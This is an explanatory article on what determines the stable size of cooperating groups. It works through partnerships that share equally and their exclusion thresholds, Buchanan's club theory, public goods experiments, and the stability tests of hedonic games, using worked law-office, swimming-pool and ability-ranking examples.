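# What determines the stable size of a cooperating group: coalition formation, entry requirements and expulsion

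## What it means for a group's size to be stable

A cooperating group has a stable size when nobody inside gains by leaving, nobody outside can gain by joining, and no set of people gains by regrouping. Economists have studied this in professional partnerships, cooperatives and international treaties, biologists in packs of hunting animals, and computer scientists in teams of software agents. They want to know how many members a group will end up with under given rules, and whether different rules would change that number. The practical purpose of both questions is to find out when groups stay small and highly cooperative and when they grow.

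A hypothetical law office costs $360,000 a year to run, however many lawyers work in it. The ablest lawyer in town would bring in $300,000 a year, and each lawyer after that $20,000 less than the one before, so that the fifteenth would bring in $20,000 and anyone after that nothing. The partners pay for the office and split the rest equally. Any lawyer who stays out earns $110,000 elsewhere. With the six ablest lawyers as partners, each takes home $190,000. A seventh lawyer, who would bring in $180,000, applies to join. That is $70,000 more than the applicant earns elsewhere, so admission would raise the lawyers' combined income. But the six partners refuse because it would cut each partner's share to about $188,600.

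The figures in this example are invented, but the economist Benjamin Ward described this reluctance in 1958, and *A Theory of Partnerships* (Levin and Tadelis, 2002) bases an account of professional firms on it. Partners who share equally admit people until the last one's contribution equals the average share. An owner who pays wages and keeps the profit hires until the last person's contribution equals the going wage. In the example, an owner would employ ten lawyers, since the tenth brings in $120,000 and the eleventh only $100,000.

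Game theorists call the people involved players. A coalition is a group of players who act together, and one person alone counts as a coalition of one. A partition divides all the players into separate coalitions. In one partition, the six partners form a coalition and every other lawyer in town is on their own. The marginal member is the person whose entry or exit is in question, taking everyone else's membership as given. In this example, that is the seventh lawyer. The exclusion threshold is the level of ability or contribution below which existing members gain by excluding or expelling someone. For the six partners, it is $190,000.

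### Three sizes that people confuse

The law office has three different "right" sizes: the size existing members like best, the size that maximises the total benefit, and the size that lasts under a given rule, which here lets anyone join and claim an equal share.

| Partners | How the office reaches this size | Share of each partner | Total gain over outside pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Existing partners choose whom to admit | $190,000 | $480,000 |
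| 10 | A planner maximises the total | $174,000 | $640,000 |
| 18 | Anyone may join | $113,000 | $60,000 |

The sizes differ because the people deciding make different comparisons. Partners compare a newcomer's contribution with their own average share, while a planner compares it with what the newcomer would earn elsewhere. The newcomer considers only whether an equal share would exceed $110,000. Under open entry, lawyers keep joining until there are eighteen, because a nineteenth would get about $107,000. By then they have used up nine-tenths of the gain that ten partners could have had.

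Equal sharing causes the gap between six and ten. If the partners could hire the seventh lawyer on a salary of $150,000, the lawyer would gain $40,000 and each partner $5,000. Farrell and Scotchmer (1988) proved more generally in *Partnerships* that when people differ in ability, equal division makes partnerships inefficiently small.

Partners' selectivity can also make a firm more profitable, however. Levin and Tadelis considered firms whose clients cannot easily judge the quality of what they buy. Such a firm can hire weaker staff without lowering its price much, so a profit-maximising owner hires too many. Partners have the same incentive, but they are also reluctant to dilute their average profit, which limits their hiring. When clients are bad enough at judging quality, the partnership is more profitable than the owner-run firm. On this account, partnerships are common in law, accounting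 and consulting because clients there buy partly on trust.

The stable size can also differ from the best size when all the members are alike. *Group size determined by fusion and fission* (Seno 2005) models animal groups in which each member's fitness (its expected success in surviving and reproducing) rises with group size up to a peak and then falls. In its numerical example, the peak comes at 20 members. Solitary animals still do better by joining a group of 20 than by staying alone, and they keep joining until the group has 90 members, when living in it is hardly better than living alone. The biologist Richard Sibly called this larger size the stable group size.

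The group size that maximises the total depends on what the animals left outside can do. If they can only live alone, the total peaks at a group size somewhere between 20 and 90, because a newcomer to a group of 20 gains a lot and harms the others only slightly. If they can found groups of their own, the total for 180 animals is highest when they form nine groups of 20.

Seno also modelled related animals, which give some weight to the success of their kin. With a relatedness of 0.2, members start turning newcomers away when the group reaches 34, but a lone outsider wants to join until it reaches 69. Between those sizes, the result depends on how much each side loses in a fight over entry. If the total losses are equal, the group stops accepting newcomers at 50. The same population can therefore settle at quite different group sizes, depending on whether members or outsiders control entry.

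### The linear public goods game

So far, each newcomer has taken a share of something that the members divide. Many groups instead produce a public good, such as street lighting, which benefits everyone in a given set of people, whether or not they contributed to it. This encourages free riders, who benefit from others' contributions without making their own.

The standard model is the linear public goods game. Each of *n* people starts with an endowment *e* and chooses how much of it, *c*, to contribute. Every unit that anyone contributes pays *m* to each of the *n* people. With *C* for the sum of all contributions, a player who contributes *c* ends up with

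(*e* − *c*) + *m* × *C*.

The game poses a dilemma when the marginal return *m* is below 1 and *nm* is above 1. Each unit I contribute then returns less than a unit to me but more than a unit to the group as a whole.

Suppose 16 people have 10 units each and *m* is 0.2. If all of them contribute everything, the total is 160 and each receives 0.2 × 160 = 32. But contributing nothing is each person's best reply, the choice that earns the most given what the others do, because each unit contributed returns only 0.2 to the contributor, a loss of 0.8 whatever the others do. A player who contributes nothing while the other fifteen contribute everything gets 10 + 0.2 × 150 = 40, and one who contributes everything while the others contribute nothing gets only 2. If all 16 choose their best reply, nobody contributes and each keeps 10, although everyone would prefer 32.

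The second condition depends on group size. When *m* is 0.2, five people who contribute everything only get their money back, so six is the smallest number that can gain by cooperating.

In the laboratory, people do not free ride completely. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, had volunteers divide tokens between a private account and a group account over ten rounds. Purely selfish players who know when the game ends should contribute nothing in any round, because nobody has a reason to contribute in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Real players start by contributing well above zero and then contribute less over time. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, found that groups of eight with a marginal return of 0.25 contributed 42% of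 their endowments in the first round and 13% in the tenth.

Weimann and colleagues tested the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that large groups will rarely provide public goods, because each member gets so little back from their own contribution. They linked four German laboratories to form groups of 100. With a marginal return of only 0.04, contributions in these groups began at 39%, nearly as high as in the groups of eight, and the average over all ten rounds was not significantly different. This is evidence against Olson on people's initial willingness to contribute. It gives less reason to expect lasting cooperation, since by the tenth round contributions in the large groups had fallen to 8%, and to 4% when the marginal return was 0.02. The best reply is a poor predictor of what people contribute at first, but a better predictor of where contributions are heading if nothing else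 in the rules changes.

### What "stable" can mean

A partition is core-stable when no set of players could form a coalition that all of them strictly prefer to their current ones. For example, an arrangement of students in shared flats is core-stable if no group of students, from any of the flats, would all be happier moving in together. A partition is Nash-stable when no single player prefers to move to another existing coalition or to be alone. The teams at a pub quiz are Nash-stable if nobody wants to join another team or play alone.

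Nash stability does not take into account the opinion of either the group that a player leaves or the group that the player joins, as *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) points out. Other versions of stability require one or both groups to consent to the move.

Which size is stable in the law office depends on the test. Six partners, with everyone else working elsewhere, are core-stable, because no other combination of lawyers could pay any of the six more than $190,000, and those left out could not cover the cost of a second office and still earn more than their outside pay. But six partners are not Nash-stable, because the seventh lawyer would gain by joining. Eighteen partners are Nash-stable, since nobody gains by leaving alone and no outsider gains by joining, but they are not core-stable, because the six ablest could leave together and rent their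 own office. Ten partners, the number that yields the most in total, fail both tests, because an eleventh lawyer would want to join and the six ablest would want to leave.

Farrell and Scotchmer showed that when partnerships can form freely, at least one core-stable partition always exists. For other kinds of group, a core-stable partition is not guaranteed to exist, and it is harder to test whether a division into groups will last.

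### Benefits that stay inside and benefits that spill out

Both tests compare the coalitions that a player might belong to. That is enough when a group's benefits stay inside it, as a law firm's profits do. Models of this sort go back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980), which studied people who care about who is in their group as well as what goods they consume. In what theorists now call a hedonic game, each player cares only about who is in their own coalition, not about how everyone else is grouped.

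A country that leaves a climate treaty still gets much of the benefit the treaty produces. After Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, any emission cuts by the remaining members still slowed the warming of Canada's climate. Whether a member would be better off leaving such a group therefore depends on what the others would do afterwards.

The public goods game shows the difference in numbers. The 16 people form a coalition whose members must each contribute all 10 of their units. If only members benefit, a member gets 32 units and a leaver gets 10, so nobody leaves. A smaller coalition would also be stable if it had at least six members. If everyone benefits, a leaver keeps 10 units and still collects 0.2 × 150 from the other fifteen's contributions, for a total of 40. At every coalition size, a leaver gets 8 units more than by staying, so members leave until none remain. The people,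 endowments and marginal return are the same in both cases.

When a group's benefits also reach outsiders, economists judge its stability by two conditions taken from the study of cartels. A coalition is internally stable when no member gains by leaving and externally stable when no outsider gains by joining. Suppose some households on a street pay for a snowplough that clears the whole road. The paying group is internally stable if no household in it would be better off keeping its money and living with whatever ploughing the rest then bought. It is externally stable if no other household would gain enough extra ploughing to justify paying.

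Such a group can hold together if the remaining members react when someone leaves. In the game above they carried on as before, which made leaving safe. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) describes treaties in which they do react. The members of a coalition take account of the harm that their emissions do to one another, but they stop counting the harm to a country that leaves, so they cut less. The leaver saves the cost of its own cuts but loses part of everyone else's. In the simplest models this is enough to hold a small coalition together, but not a large one.

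### The order of the work

To predict or design a group's size, it helps to start with what the marginal member would add for the others and take from them. Those values can be used to test which groups would last, with one test for benefits that stay inside the group and another for benefits that spill out. The answer also depends on the entry rule, which sets who may join and who may refuse them, so that comes next. The requirements follow, meaning how much each member must contribute and how many must join before anyone's obligations begin. The last step is enforcement, with expulsion as the strongest penalty, because if members expect no penalty for ignoring a requirement, their best reply is again to contribute nothing.

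## Calculating what one more member adds and costs

A new member usually affects more than the group's income, which is all the partners in the law office considered when they judged the seventh lawyer. Everyone's share of the fixed costs falls, the group gains the newcomer's ability, and the others may become more productive because they can specialise. But shared facilities get more crowded and decisions take longer. The existing members may also become more or less willing to do their part.

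### Lower dues and more crowding

The economist James Buchanan, in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), asked how many people should share something like a swimming pool if they split its cost. He treated the number of people sharing as a choice, like how much to buy, whereas the leading theory of the time sorted goods into public and private ones. Each extra member lowers the others' dues but adds to the crowding. A member is best off at the size where the loss from one more person's crowding equals the saving in dues.

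Suppose a pool costs *F* a year, and belonging to a club of *n* families is worth *b*(*n*) to each family before dues. Each family's net benefit is

*b*(*n*) − *F*/*n*.

One more family cuts each family's dues by *F*/*n* − *F*/(*n* + 1), which equals *F*/[*n*(*n* + 1)]. The club should stop growing once the enjoyment each family would lose to crowding, *b*(*n*) − *b*(*n* + 1), exceeds that saving.

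A hypothetical swimming pool costs $40,000 a year, split equally among member families. Each family values membership at $1,500, less $4 for every family in the club. When a second family joins, the first saves $20,000. The hundredth family saves each of the others $4.04, more than the $4 each loses to crowding, but the 101st would save them only $3.96. The best size is therefore 100 families. Each pays $400 in dues, loses $400 to crowding and comes out $700 ahead.

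The best membership also depends on the size of the pool, and Buchanan's conditions determine both. If a pool twice as big costs $70,000 and halves the crowding cost to $2, the best membership is 187 and each family's net gain is $752. If a pool three times as big costs $110,000 and cuts the crowding cost to a third, the best membership is 287, but each family's net gain is only $734. The families should therefore build the double-sized pool and limit membership to 187.

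A pure public good never gets crowded, so each extra member lowers the dues without making anyone worse off, and any finite club is too small. For a purely private good, the best club is one person or one household. Most goods fall in between, and where a good falls can differ from person to person. Buchanan observed that low- and middle-income communities share swimming pools while richer ones have private pools. That fits the theory if saving on dues matters less to people who can easily afford their own pool.

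The theory leaves out clubs that people join for each other's company, as Buchanan acknowledged. It also counts only the members' benefit, so what an outside family would gain by joining does not affect the calculated group size.

The effort of reaching agreement limits a group's size much as crowding does. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, argued that a collective decision tends to take more effort than the individual decisions behind it combined, because people must make up their own minds and then reconcile their views. The number of pairs who might disagree grows faster than the group, from 10 pairs among five people to 45 among ten.

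### The ability a newcomer needs

Buchanan's swimmers are all alike, so it makes no difference which of them joins. When people differ in ability, a group has to decide whom to admit as well as how many. *Coalition Formation with Heterogeneous Agents* (Castañeda Álvarez, 2021) reviews and extends Farrell and Scotchmer's model of partnerships, in which a group's output is its members' total ability multiplied by a scale factor, *g*(*n*), that depends on the number of members, *n*. If *g*(*n*) rises from 1 for one person to 1.2 for two, each person is 20% more productive in a pair than alone.

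Members share output equally, so each receives the group's average ability times the scale factor. In a group of *n* people with average ability *A*, the share is

*g*(*n*) × *A*.

If a person of ability *x* joins, total ability becomes *nA* + *x* and the share becomes

*g*(*n* + 1) × (*nA* + *x*)/(*n* + 1).

The existing members lose nothing by admitting the newcomer if the new share is at least as large as the old one. Multiplying both sides of that comparison by (*n* + 1)/*g*(*n* + 1) and then subtracting *nA* gives the exclusion threshold:

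*x* ≥ *A*[(*n* + 1)*g*(*n*)/*g*(*n* + 1) − *n*].

A newcomer must not lower the average share. The newcomer may be less able than the average member, as long as the gain from a larger group makes up for the difference.

Suppose six people have abilities of 10, 9, 8, 4, 3 and 2, and the scale factors for groups of one to six are 1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.35, 1.38 and 1.4. The most able person starts alone and considers the others in order of ability.

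| Current members | Average ability | Share of each | Ability needed to enter | Next applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 9, admitted |
| 10 and 9 | 9.5 | 11.4 | 7.3 | 8, admitted |
| 10, 9 and 8 | 9 | 11.7 | 7.7 | 4, refused |

Admitting the person of ability 4, who can produce only 4 alone, would raise the group's output by 6.75, from 35.1 to 41.85. The newcomer's own work would account for 5.4 of the increase, and the other 1.35 would come from the three existing members becoming more productive. The three refuse because an equal share would give the newcomer about 3.7 more than the newcomer adds, cutting each existing member's share from 11.7 to about 10.5.

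### What raises and lowers the threshold

The formula is easier to read in terms of growth. If one more member raises the scale factor by a fraction *r*, the threshold is

*A*[1 − (*n* + 1) × *r*/(1 + *r*)].

With no scale gain (*r* = 0), the newcomer must be as able as the average member. If growing from four members to five brings a 10% gain, the threshold falls to about 55% of the average. The same gain on growing from nine members to ten lowers the threshold to 9%, because the newcomer makes nine people more productive instead of four. If crowding reduces the scale factor by 5% when the group grows from four to five, the newcomer must be 26% better than the average.

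A large group is therefore more tolerant than a small one only if adding a member still brings a similar percentage gain. In the six-person example, the gain shrinks from 20% for the second member to under 4% for the fourth. As a result, the threshold rises from 6.7 to 7.7, even though the members' average ability falls.

Coordination effort also favors a smaller group. The second and third members of the trio each gain by belonging, but adding the third raises each share by only 0.3. If the meetings and arguments that come with each extra member took more than 0.3 from everyone, the 10 and the 9 would do better to remain a pair.

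The threshold is a proportion of the average, so a given gap in ability matters less among very able people. Someone 10 points below a group's average has 90% of that average if it is 100, but only 50% if it is 20. Farrell and Scotchmer found that abler people therefore form larger groups when abilities are spread evenly over a range, as Castañeda Álvarez explains.

### Paying people for what they add

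Levin and Tadelis showed that an equal-sharing partnership may also unravel when abler people can earn more elsewhere, because the ablest refuse to share. Suppose the strongest member of the trio, the 10, gets an outside offer of 12 and leaves. The other two, the 9 and the 8, then make only 10.2 each. If the stronger of them now gets an outside offer of 10.5, which they would have turned down before, it is enough to break up the pair.

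Israeli kibbutzim, which traditionally paid all members the same, had trouble with both who joined and who left. Economist Ran Abramitzky's *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* followed individuals over time and found that people who joined had been earning less than those who did not, and that people who left were more skilled than those who stayed. Common ownership slowed the departures because people who left could not take a share of the property with them, according to Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*. From 1998, many kibbutzim replaced equal pay with pay based on productivity, according to the Cato Institute.

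A natural remedy is to pay people their marginal contribution, the amount by which output would fall without them. The trio could offer the person of ability 4 any amount between 4 and 6.75, and everyone would gain. The person of ability 3 would then add 5.07 and the person of ability 2 would add 3.48, each more than that person could produce alone. All six would end up in one group producing 50.4.

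When each of the six members demands what the group would lose if that member left, their claims add up to 54, which is more than the group produces. Each claim includes the boost that one member's presence gives to everyone else's productivity, so the members claim the same scale gain several times. The claims match the output only when one more member would bring no further scale gain. Until then, the members need an agreement on who gets the gain.

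Morelli and Park (2014), in *Internal Hierarchy and Stable Coalition Structures*, studied parties, firms and gangs that compete for members and choose their own pay scales. They assumed that everyone can observe everyone else's ability, and that the output of a coalition of any given size is proportional to its members' total ability. Under these assumptions, a division of a large enough population into coalitions is stable if and only if each coalition has an efficient size and pays each member their marginal contribution.

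Morelli and Park also found that stable systems with more equal pay have fewer coalitions. In their model, pay follows ability. In one case they worked out, two rival coalitions take alternate people from the ability ranking, while four rivals each take every fourth person. With more rivals, the members of each coalition therefore differ more in ability and in pay. This doesn't contradict Farrell and Scotchmer's conclusion that equal sharing makes groups too small, because Farrell and Scotchmer imposed equal shares. Morelli and Park's result gives no reason to think that forcing a group to pay equally would make it grow.

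Castañeda Álvarez examined a simpler rule, pay in proportion to ability, which always uses up the output exactly. Each member earns their own ability times the scale factor. When the 4 joins the trio, the 10 goes from 13 to 13.5, the 9 from 11.7 to 12.15 and the 8 from 10.4 to 10.8, while the newcomer earns 5.4. Nobody loses by having a weaker colleague, so there is no exclusion threshold as long as growth brings any gain. Castañeda Álvarez proved that the only stable partition is then a single group of everyone. (Her test of stability is a kind of vote: a partition fails if another one would make more people better off than worse off.)

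Groups stay smaller under this rule if size itself burdens members. Among people equally burdened by size, the abler ones want a larger group because the same scale factor multiplies a greater ability, so members disagree about when to stop growing. Castañeda Álvarez found that if each person's burden is also proportional to ability, they all want to grow until the scale gain from one more member no longer exceeds the added burden.

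Changing the rule would leave some members worse off, however. The 8 earns 11.7 in the equal-sharing trio but would earn only 11.2 under proportional pay, even in the group of six, while the 10 would go from 11.7 to 14. Many real partnerships compromise. *On surplus-sharing in partnerships* (2016) analyses a common type of agreement that divides a fixed fraction of the surplus equally and the rest in proportion to contributions. In the six-person example, all three members of the trio would gain by admitting the 4 if less than about 24% of output were shared equally.

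All these alternatives to equal sharing require some measure of what each person contributes. Scholars disagree about how hard this is. According to Levin and Tadelis, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that managing a lawyer preparing a case is much harder than managing dockers loading a truck. Henry Hansmann replied in 1996 that professional firms monitor individuals remarkably closely, because the quantity and quality of their work are fairly easy to observe. If Hansmann is right, something other than the difficulty of measuring contributions must explain why so many of these firms share equally.

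One possible explanation for equal sharing is motivation. In an equal partnership of *N* people, each partner supplies all of their own effort but receives only 1/*N* of the profit it produces. Bartling and von Siemens (2007), in *Equal Sharing Rules in Partnerships*, assumed that partners can see who is working but cannot prove it in court, so a contract can depend only on total output. They also assumed that people dislike earning more than their colleagues, after allowing for effort, and dislike earning less at least as much. Under an unequal contract, the worst-paid partner is behind the others even when everyone works, and so has the weakest reason to work. Moving money to that partner strengthens the weakest incentive without harming the others' incentives. So if any contract that pays out the whole profit can get all the partners to work, an equal one can too.

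Bartling and von Siemens add that this mechanism weakens as a partnership grows, unless returns to scale are increasing. They cite data on American medical practices, where 54% of practices with three to five physicians share equally, compared with 42% of those with six or seven and roughly 20–30% of larger ones. The same pattern could also arise if larger practices have a wider range of abilities and their best physicians refuse to subsidise the others. According to Huddart and Liang (2005), in *Profit Sharing and Monitoring in Partnerships*, a partnership can limit shirking by staying small or by monitoring its members.

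### How size affects the willingness to contribute

In the linear public goods game, contributing nothing is the best reply in a group of any size. That can change when the same people meet repeatedly and stop cooperating after a failure. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) showed in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* that adding members to such a group can first strengthen and then weaken the incentive to contribute.

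In a hypothetical file-sharing group, each member has a chance *q* each week of finding a file that the others want. Sharing it lowers the finder's payoff by *c* and raises the payoff of every member who found nothing by *u*. A second file shared in the same week adds no benefit. If a week passes without a file, everyone stops sharing for good.

A finder is tempted to keep quiet, because someone else may share. The chance that nobody else has a file, which is the only case in which keeping quiet does damage, is α = (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1). It shrinks as the group grows. But a larger group is also worth more to preserve, since in weeks when I find nothing, somebody else is more likely to have a file. If members value next week's benefits at a fraction δ of this week's, sharing is a best reply when

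α[(1 − α)(1 − *q*)*u*/*c* − 1] ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

Suppose *q* is 20%, sharing costs 2, a file is worth 10 and δ is 0.8. The right-hand side is then 0.25. The left-hand side is negative for a group of two, 0.28 for three, and peaks at 0.56 for five. It falls to 0.28 for eleven and 0.23 for twelve, so groups of three to eleven can keep sharing going. A pair is too small because neither member can expect enough from the other in future, and twelve is too many because there is a 91% chance that someone else has a file this week.

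Within this range, nobody gains by withholding a file, but sharing may not last. In a group of three, there is a 51% chance each week that nobody finds anything, and sharing would then end even though nobody had cheated. Wang and Zudenkova therefore also allow for groups that resume cooperating after a pause. They found that when contributing is a small enough burden, free-riding can be the stronger effect at every group size, so that adding members always weakens the incentive to contribute.

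A 2011 study by Zhang and Zhu found that when an outside event reduced the number of contributors to Chinese Wikipedia, those who remained contributed less on average. Chinese Wikipedia was a large group, so if there is a size beyond which growth discourages contributions, it can be very large.

Experiments with one-off games suggest that cooperation also depends on whether its benefit grows with the group. Barcelo and Capraro, in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (2015), compared two games. In a public goods game, where full cooperation is worth more to each person in a larger group, groups of forty cooperated more than groups of four. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the benefit of full cooperation stays fixed but a larger group needs more people to earn it, pairs cooperated more than groups of eleven.

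Many real public goods lie between these cases. The first few volunteers at a food bank achieve a lot, but beyond some number, another volunteer has nothing left to do. Capraro and Barcelo (2015) tested this pattern in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, with 1,195 people in groups of 3 to 100. Each of the first ten cooperators added 5 cents to everyone's payment, and further cooperators added nothing. Cooperating always left a person worse off than not cooperating. The cooperation rate rose by almost 2 percentage points per additional member up to a group size of 15, then fell by about 0.2 points per additional member.

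Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, did not find that cooperation fell in larger groups. They had the same people play in groups of 5 to 40, and larger groups tended to cooperate more, though the rise was uneven. It made no difference whether the benefit stopped growing at ten cooperators or at twenty. This result conflicts less with Capraro and Barcelo's than it seems, because at the rate they measured, cooperation would drop by only 4 or 5 points between groups of 15 and 40. With 107 people completing the experiment, Pereda and colleagues could easily have missed such a small change. Their participants also played in the largest group first and the smallest last, over several months, so people losing interest in cooperating would have produced the same pattern. About half of the participants never cooperated at any size and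 nearly a tenth always did, so any effect of group size came from the remaining two-fifths.

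## Testing whether a division into groups will last

A group can decide whether to admit one applicant by working out what it would gain and lose. Predicting who ends up with whom also requires considering rejected applicants, who can form their own groups and draw members away from existing ones. In the six-person example, the 10, the 9 and the 8 turn away the 4. Whether the 4 then works alone, with the 3, or with both the 3 and the 2 depends on what those three prefer.

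### Ranking the possible groups

In a hedonic game, players care only about who is in their own coalition. The game consists of a set of players and each player's ranking of all the coalitions they could belong to, with ties allowed. Its outcome is a partition of the players into coalitions. If the players are A, B and C, then A ranks four coalitions: A alone, A with B, A with C, and all three together. With 20 players, each one ranks 524,288 coalitions.

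Castañeda Álvarez points out that any fixed rule for sharing income produces a hedonic game, because the membership of a group then determines what each member earns. The law office is therefore one too.

Greenberg and Dreze's original model covered the goods people consume as well as the groups they join. They found that one coalition may have to transfer goods to another to reach an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. For example, a football club may pay another club to release a player. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, studied the simpler game in which only membership matters.

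### Whose consent a move needs

In a partition *π*, player *i* belongs to the coalition *π*(*i*). A coalition *S* blocks the partition if every player *i* in *S* strictly prefers *S* to *π*(*i*). The partition is core-stable if no coalition blocks it.

The other tests concern a single player *i* who moves to another coalition *C*, or to an empty *C* to be alone. The partition is Nash-stable if no player strictly prefers joining any *C* to staying in their current coalition, *π*(*i*). Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, set out three versions of this test in which other players can veto a move that would make them worse off. Under individual stability, the members of *C* can veto the move. Under contractual Nash stability, the members *i* leaves behind can, as when a contract forbids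 a partner to quit without the others' agreement. Under contractual individual stability, either group can.

The choice of test matters a great deal in the law office. The table assumes that the ablest lawyers join first.

| Test | Who must agree to a change | Office sizes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Core stability | Everyone in the new coalition | 6 |
| Nash stability | Only the person moving | 18 |
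| Individual stability | The mover and the group joined | 6 to 18 |
| Contractual Nash stability | The mover and the group left | 18 |
| Contractual individual stability | The mover and both groups | 6 to 18 |

Adding a veto can only rule out moves. A Nash-stable partition is therefore also individually stable and contractually Nash-stable, and a partition with either of those two properties is also contractually individually stable.

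Core stability does not fit this ordering, as the offices of six and eighteen show. A core-stable partition can even fail to be individually stable. Suppose I would like to join you and you do not care either way. The partition in which we are both alone is core-stable, because you would not strictly gain by pairing with me, but it is not individually stable, because I would gain by joining you and you would lose nothing. Theorists rule out such cases with the strict core, in which a coalition can block a partition if at least one member gains and none loses.

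Thirteen sizes of the law office are individually stable, so this test predicts little about how large the office will be. If the partners control admissions from the start, they stop at six. But if they take control when the office already has twelve members, it stays at twelve. Each partner then earns $160,000, so nobody wants to leave on their own, and the partners refuse a thirteenth. Under this test, a group's size can depend on its history as well as its current rules.

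### Preferences that go round in a circle

In some hedonic games, no partition is core-stable. Suppose A prefers B to C as a partner, B prefers C to A, and C prefers A to B. All three prefer being in any pair to being alone or in a trio. Each of the five possible partitions then has at least one pair that blocks it.

| Partition | Blocking pair | Why both gain |
|---|---|---|
| All three alone | A and B | Each prefers a pair to being alone |
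| All three together | A and B | Each prefers a pair to a trio |
| A with B, C alone | B and C | B prefers C to A, and C is no longer alone |
| B with C, A alone | C and A | C prefers A to B, and A is no longer alone |
| C with A, B alone | A and B | A prefers B to C, and B is no longer alone |

The last three partitions repeat in an endless cycle. Each consists of one pair and one person alone, so the group sizes stay the same although the membership keeps changing.

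The circle stops if people need their partner's consent to leave. B cannot leave A for C, because A would be worse off, so each of the three pairings is contractually individually stable. The trio is also stable if people can only move one at a time and everyone prefers it to being alone. Nobody then gains by leaving, which makes the trio Nash-stable.

Circles can also arise when everyone likes large groups. Kung (2009), in *Coalition Formation with Local Public Goods and Group-Size Effect*, studied people who choose a public good to share and who prefer to share it with more people, as members of a political party may want it to be large enough to win. In one of Kung's examples, each of seven people values a group at their liking for its good plus the number of members. Two people always choose the first good and two others always choose the third, but the remaining three never settle:

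- Players 1 and 2 share the second good, which gives player 1 a value of 6. Player 1 can get 6.5 by going with player 3 to join the pair at the first good.
- That leaves player 2 alone with a value of 5.5. Player 2 can get 5.7 by going with player 3 to join the pair at the third good.
- Player 1 now has two companions instead of three and a value of 5.5, so players 1 and 2 go back to sharing the second good.

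Every move benefits everyone in the newly formed group, including the people who were already there.

Kung proved that a core-stable outcome exists under three conditions. First, everyone values group size alike. Second, a group that gains members can still choose any good it could choose before. Third, the people can be arranged along a line, or more generally a branching tree, so that those who prefer one good to another by more than any given amount are always next to each other. For example, towns along a road might choose where to build shared clinics, with each town's benefit falling steadily with its distance from the clinic. The towns that strongly prefer one site to another then form an unbroken stretch of the road.

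### Groups that all their members rank first

Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001), in *Core in a Simple Coalition Formation Game*, gave another condition that rules out circles. As Castañeda Álvarez explains, every possible set of players must contain a top coalition, which is a group whose members all prefer it to any other group they could form within that set. A, B and C do not meet this condition because A's favourite group is A with B, but B's favourite is B with C.

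When the condition holds, a simple procedure finds a core-stable partition. It sets aside a top coalition among all the players, then a top coalition among those who remain, and so on until nobody is left. No blocking coalition can include anyone from the first group, because everyone in that group is already in their favourite coalition. Members of the second group could only do better with someone from the first group, who would refuse, and the same argument applies to each later group.

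Equal sharing always meets the condition. Everyone in a group receives the same amount, so a single list of all possible groups, ordered from the highest share to the lowest, gives every player's ranking of the groups they could join. The group at the top is a top coalition. After some people are removed, the highest group on the list that includes none of them is a top coalition for those who remain.

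The six-person example has 63 possible groups, but few need checking. For any group size, the most able people available produce the highest share, so it is enough to compare the most able person alone, the two most able, and so on.

| People available | Share in a group of the ablest 1, 2, 3 and so on | Group that forms |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 8, 4, 3, 2 | 10, 11.4, **11.7**, 10.5, 9.4, 8.4 | 10, 9 and 8 |
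| 4, 3, 2 | 4, **4.2**, 3.9 | 4 and 3 |
| 2 | **2** | 2 alone |

The three groups produce 35.1, 8.4 and 2, for a total of 45.5. All six members in one group would produce 50.4, or 8.4 each. The 4, the 3 and the 2 would gain a total of 14.8 from merging, while the other three would lose a total of 9.9. The gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off, but equal sharing does not allow it.

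Admitting people one at a time produces the same trio in this case, but it can fail when several people have to start together. Suppose three people have abilities of 10, 9 and 9. They are no more productive in pairs than alone, but 50% more productive as a trio. The person with ability 10 would refuse to pair with either of the others, because sharing equally would lower that person's income to 9.5. In the trio, each would earn 14. The exclusion threshold doesn't identify this group because it applies to one newcomer at a time, but the top-coalition procedure does because it compares groups of every size.

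### How equal sharing shapes the groups

Farrell and Scotchmer used this procedure to prove that partnerships that share equally always have a core-stable partition, and that it is unique unless some groups tie. Castañeda Álvarez describes two further properties. First, each group covers an unbroken stretch of the ability ranking, because the best group takes the most able people down to some cutoff, the next group starts just below it, and so on. Second, nobody earns less than a less able person. If someone did, they could take that person's place, and they and their new colleagues would all gain.

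These groups stay inefficiently small because admitting a less able newcomer lowers average ability, which reduces the existing members' income. This is not a loss to society, since the newcomer has the same ability inside the group as outside it. In the model, the scale factor always rises with size, so a single group of everyone would produce the most. If larger groups suffered from crowding, the best size would be smaller, and so would the loss from equal sharing.

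Farrell and Scotchmer's finding that abler people form larger groups follows from the formula for each share. Suppose abilities are one point apart and the ablest person available has ability *h*. The ablest *n* people then have an average ability of *h* − (*n* − 1)/2, and each receives

*g*(*n*) × [*h* − (*n* − 1)/2].

Each additional person lowers the average by half a point. That drop matters less when the average is high, so more capable groups keep growing for longer.

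For example, suppose twenty people have abilities from 20 down to 1, with the same scale factors as in the six-person example and no further gain from growing beyond six. The top-coalition procedure groups the four most able people, then the next four, then forms two groups of three and two pairs. The last two people work alone.

This result depends on abilities being evenly spaced. If each person were instead 90% as able as the next one up, adding a member to a group of a given size would lower its average ability by the same percentage at every level. With the same scale factors, people would form groups of three all the way down the ranking until too few were left. If the most able person had an ability of 100 and the runner-up only 50, the most able would work alone, because a pair would give each of them only 90. Equal sharing may therefore lead to the smallest groups at the top in fields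 where a few people are far more able than the rest.

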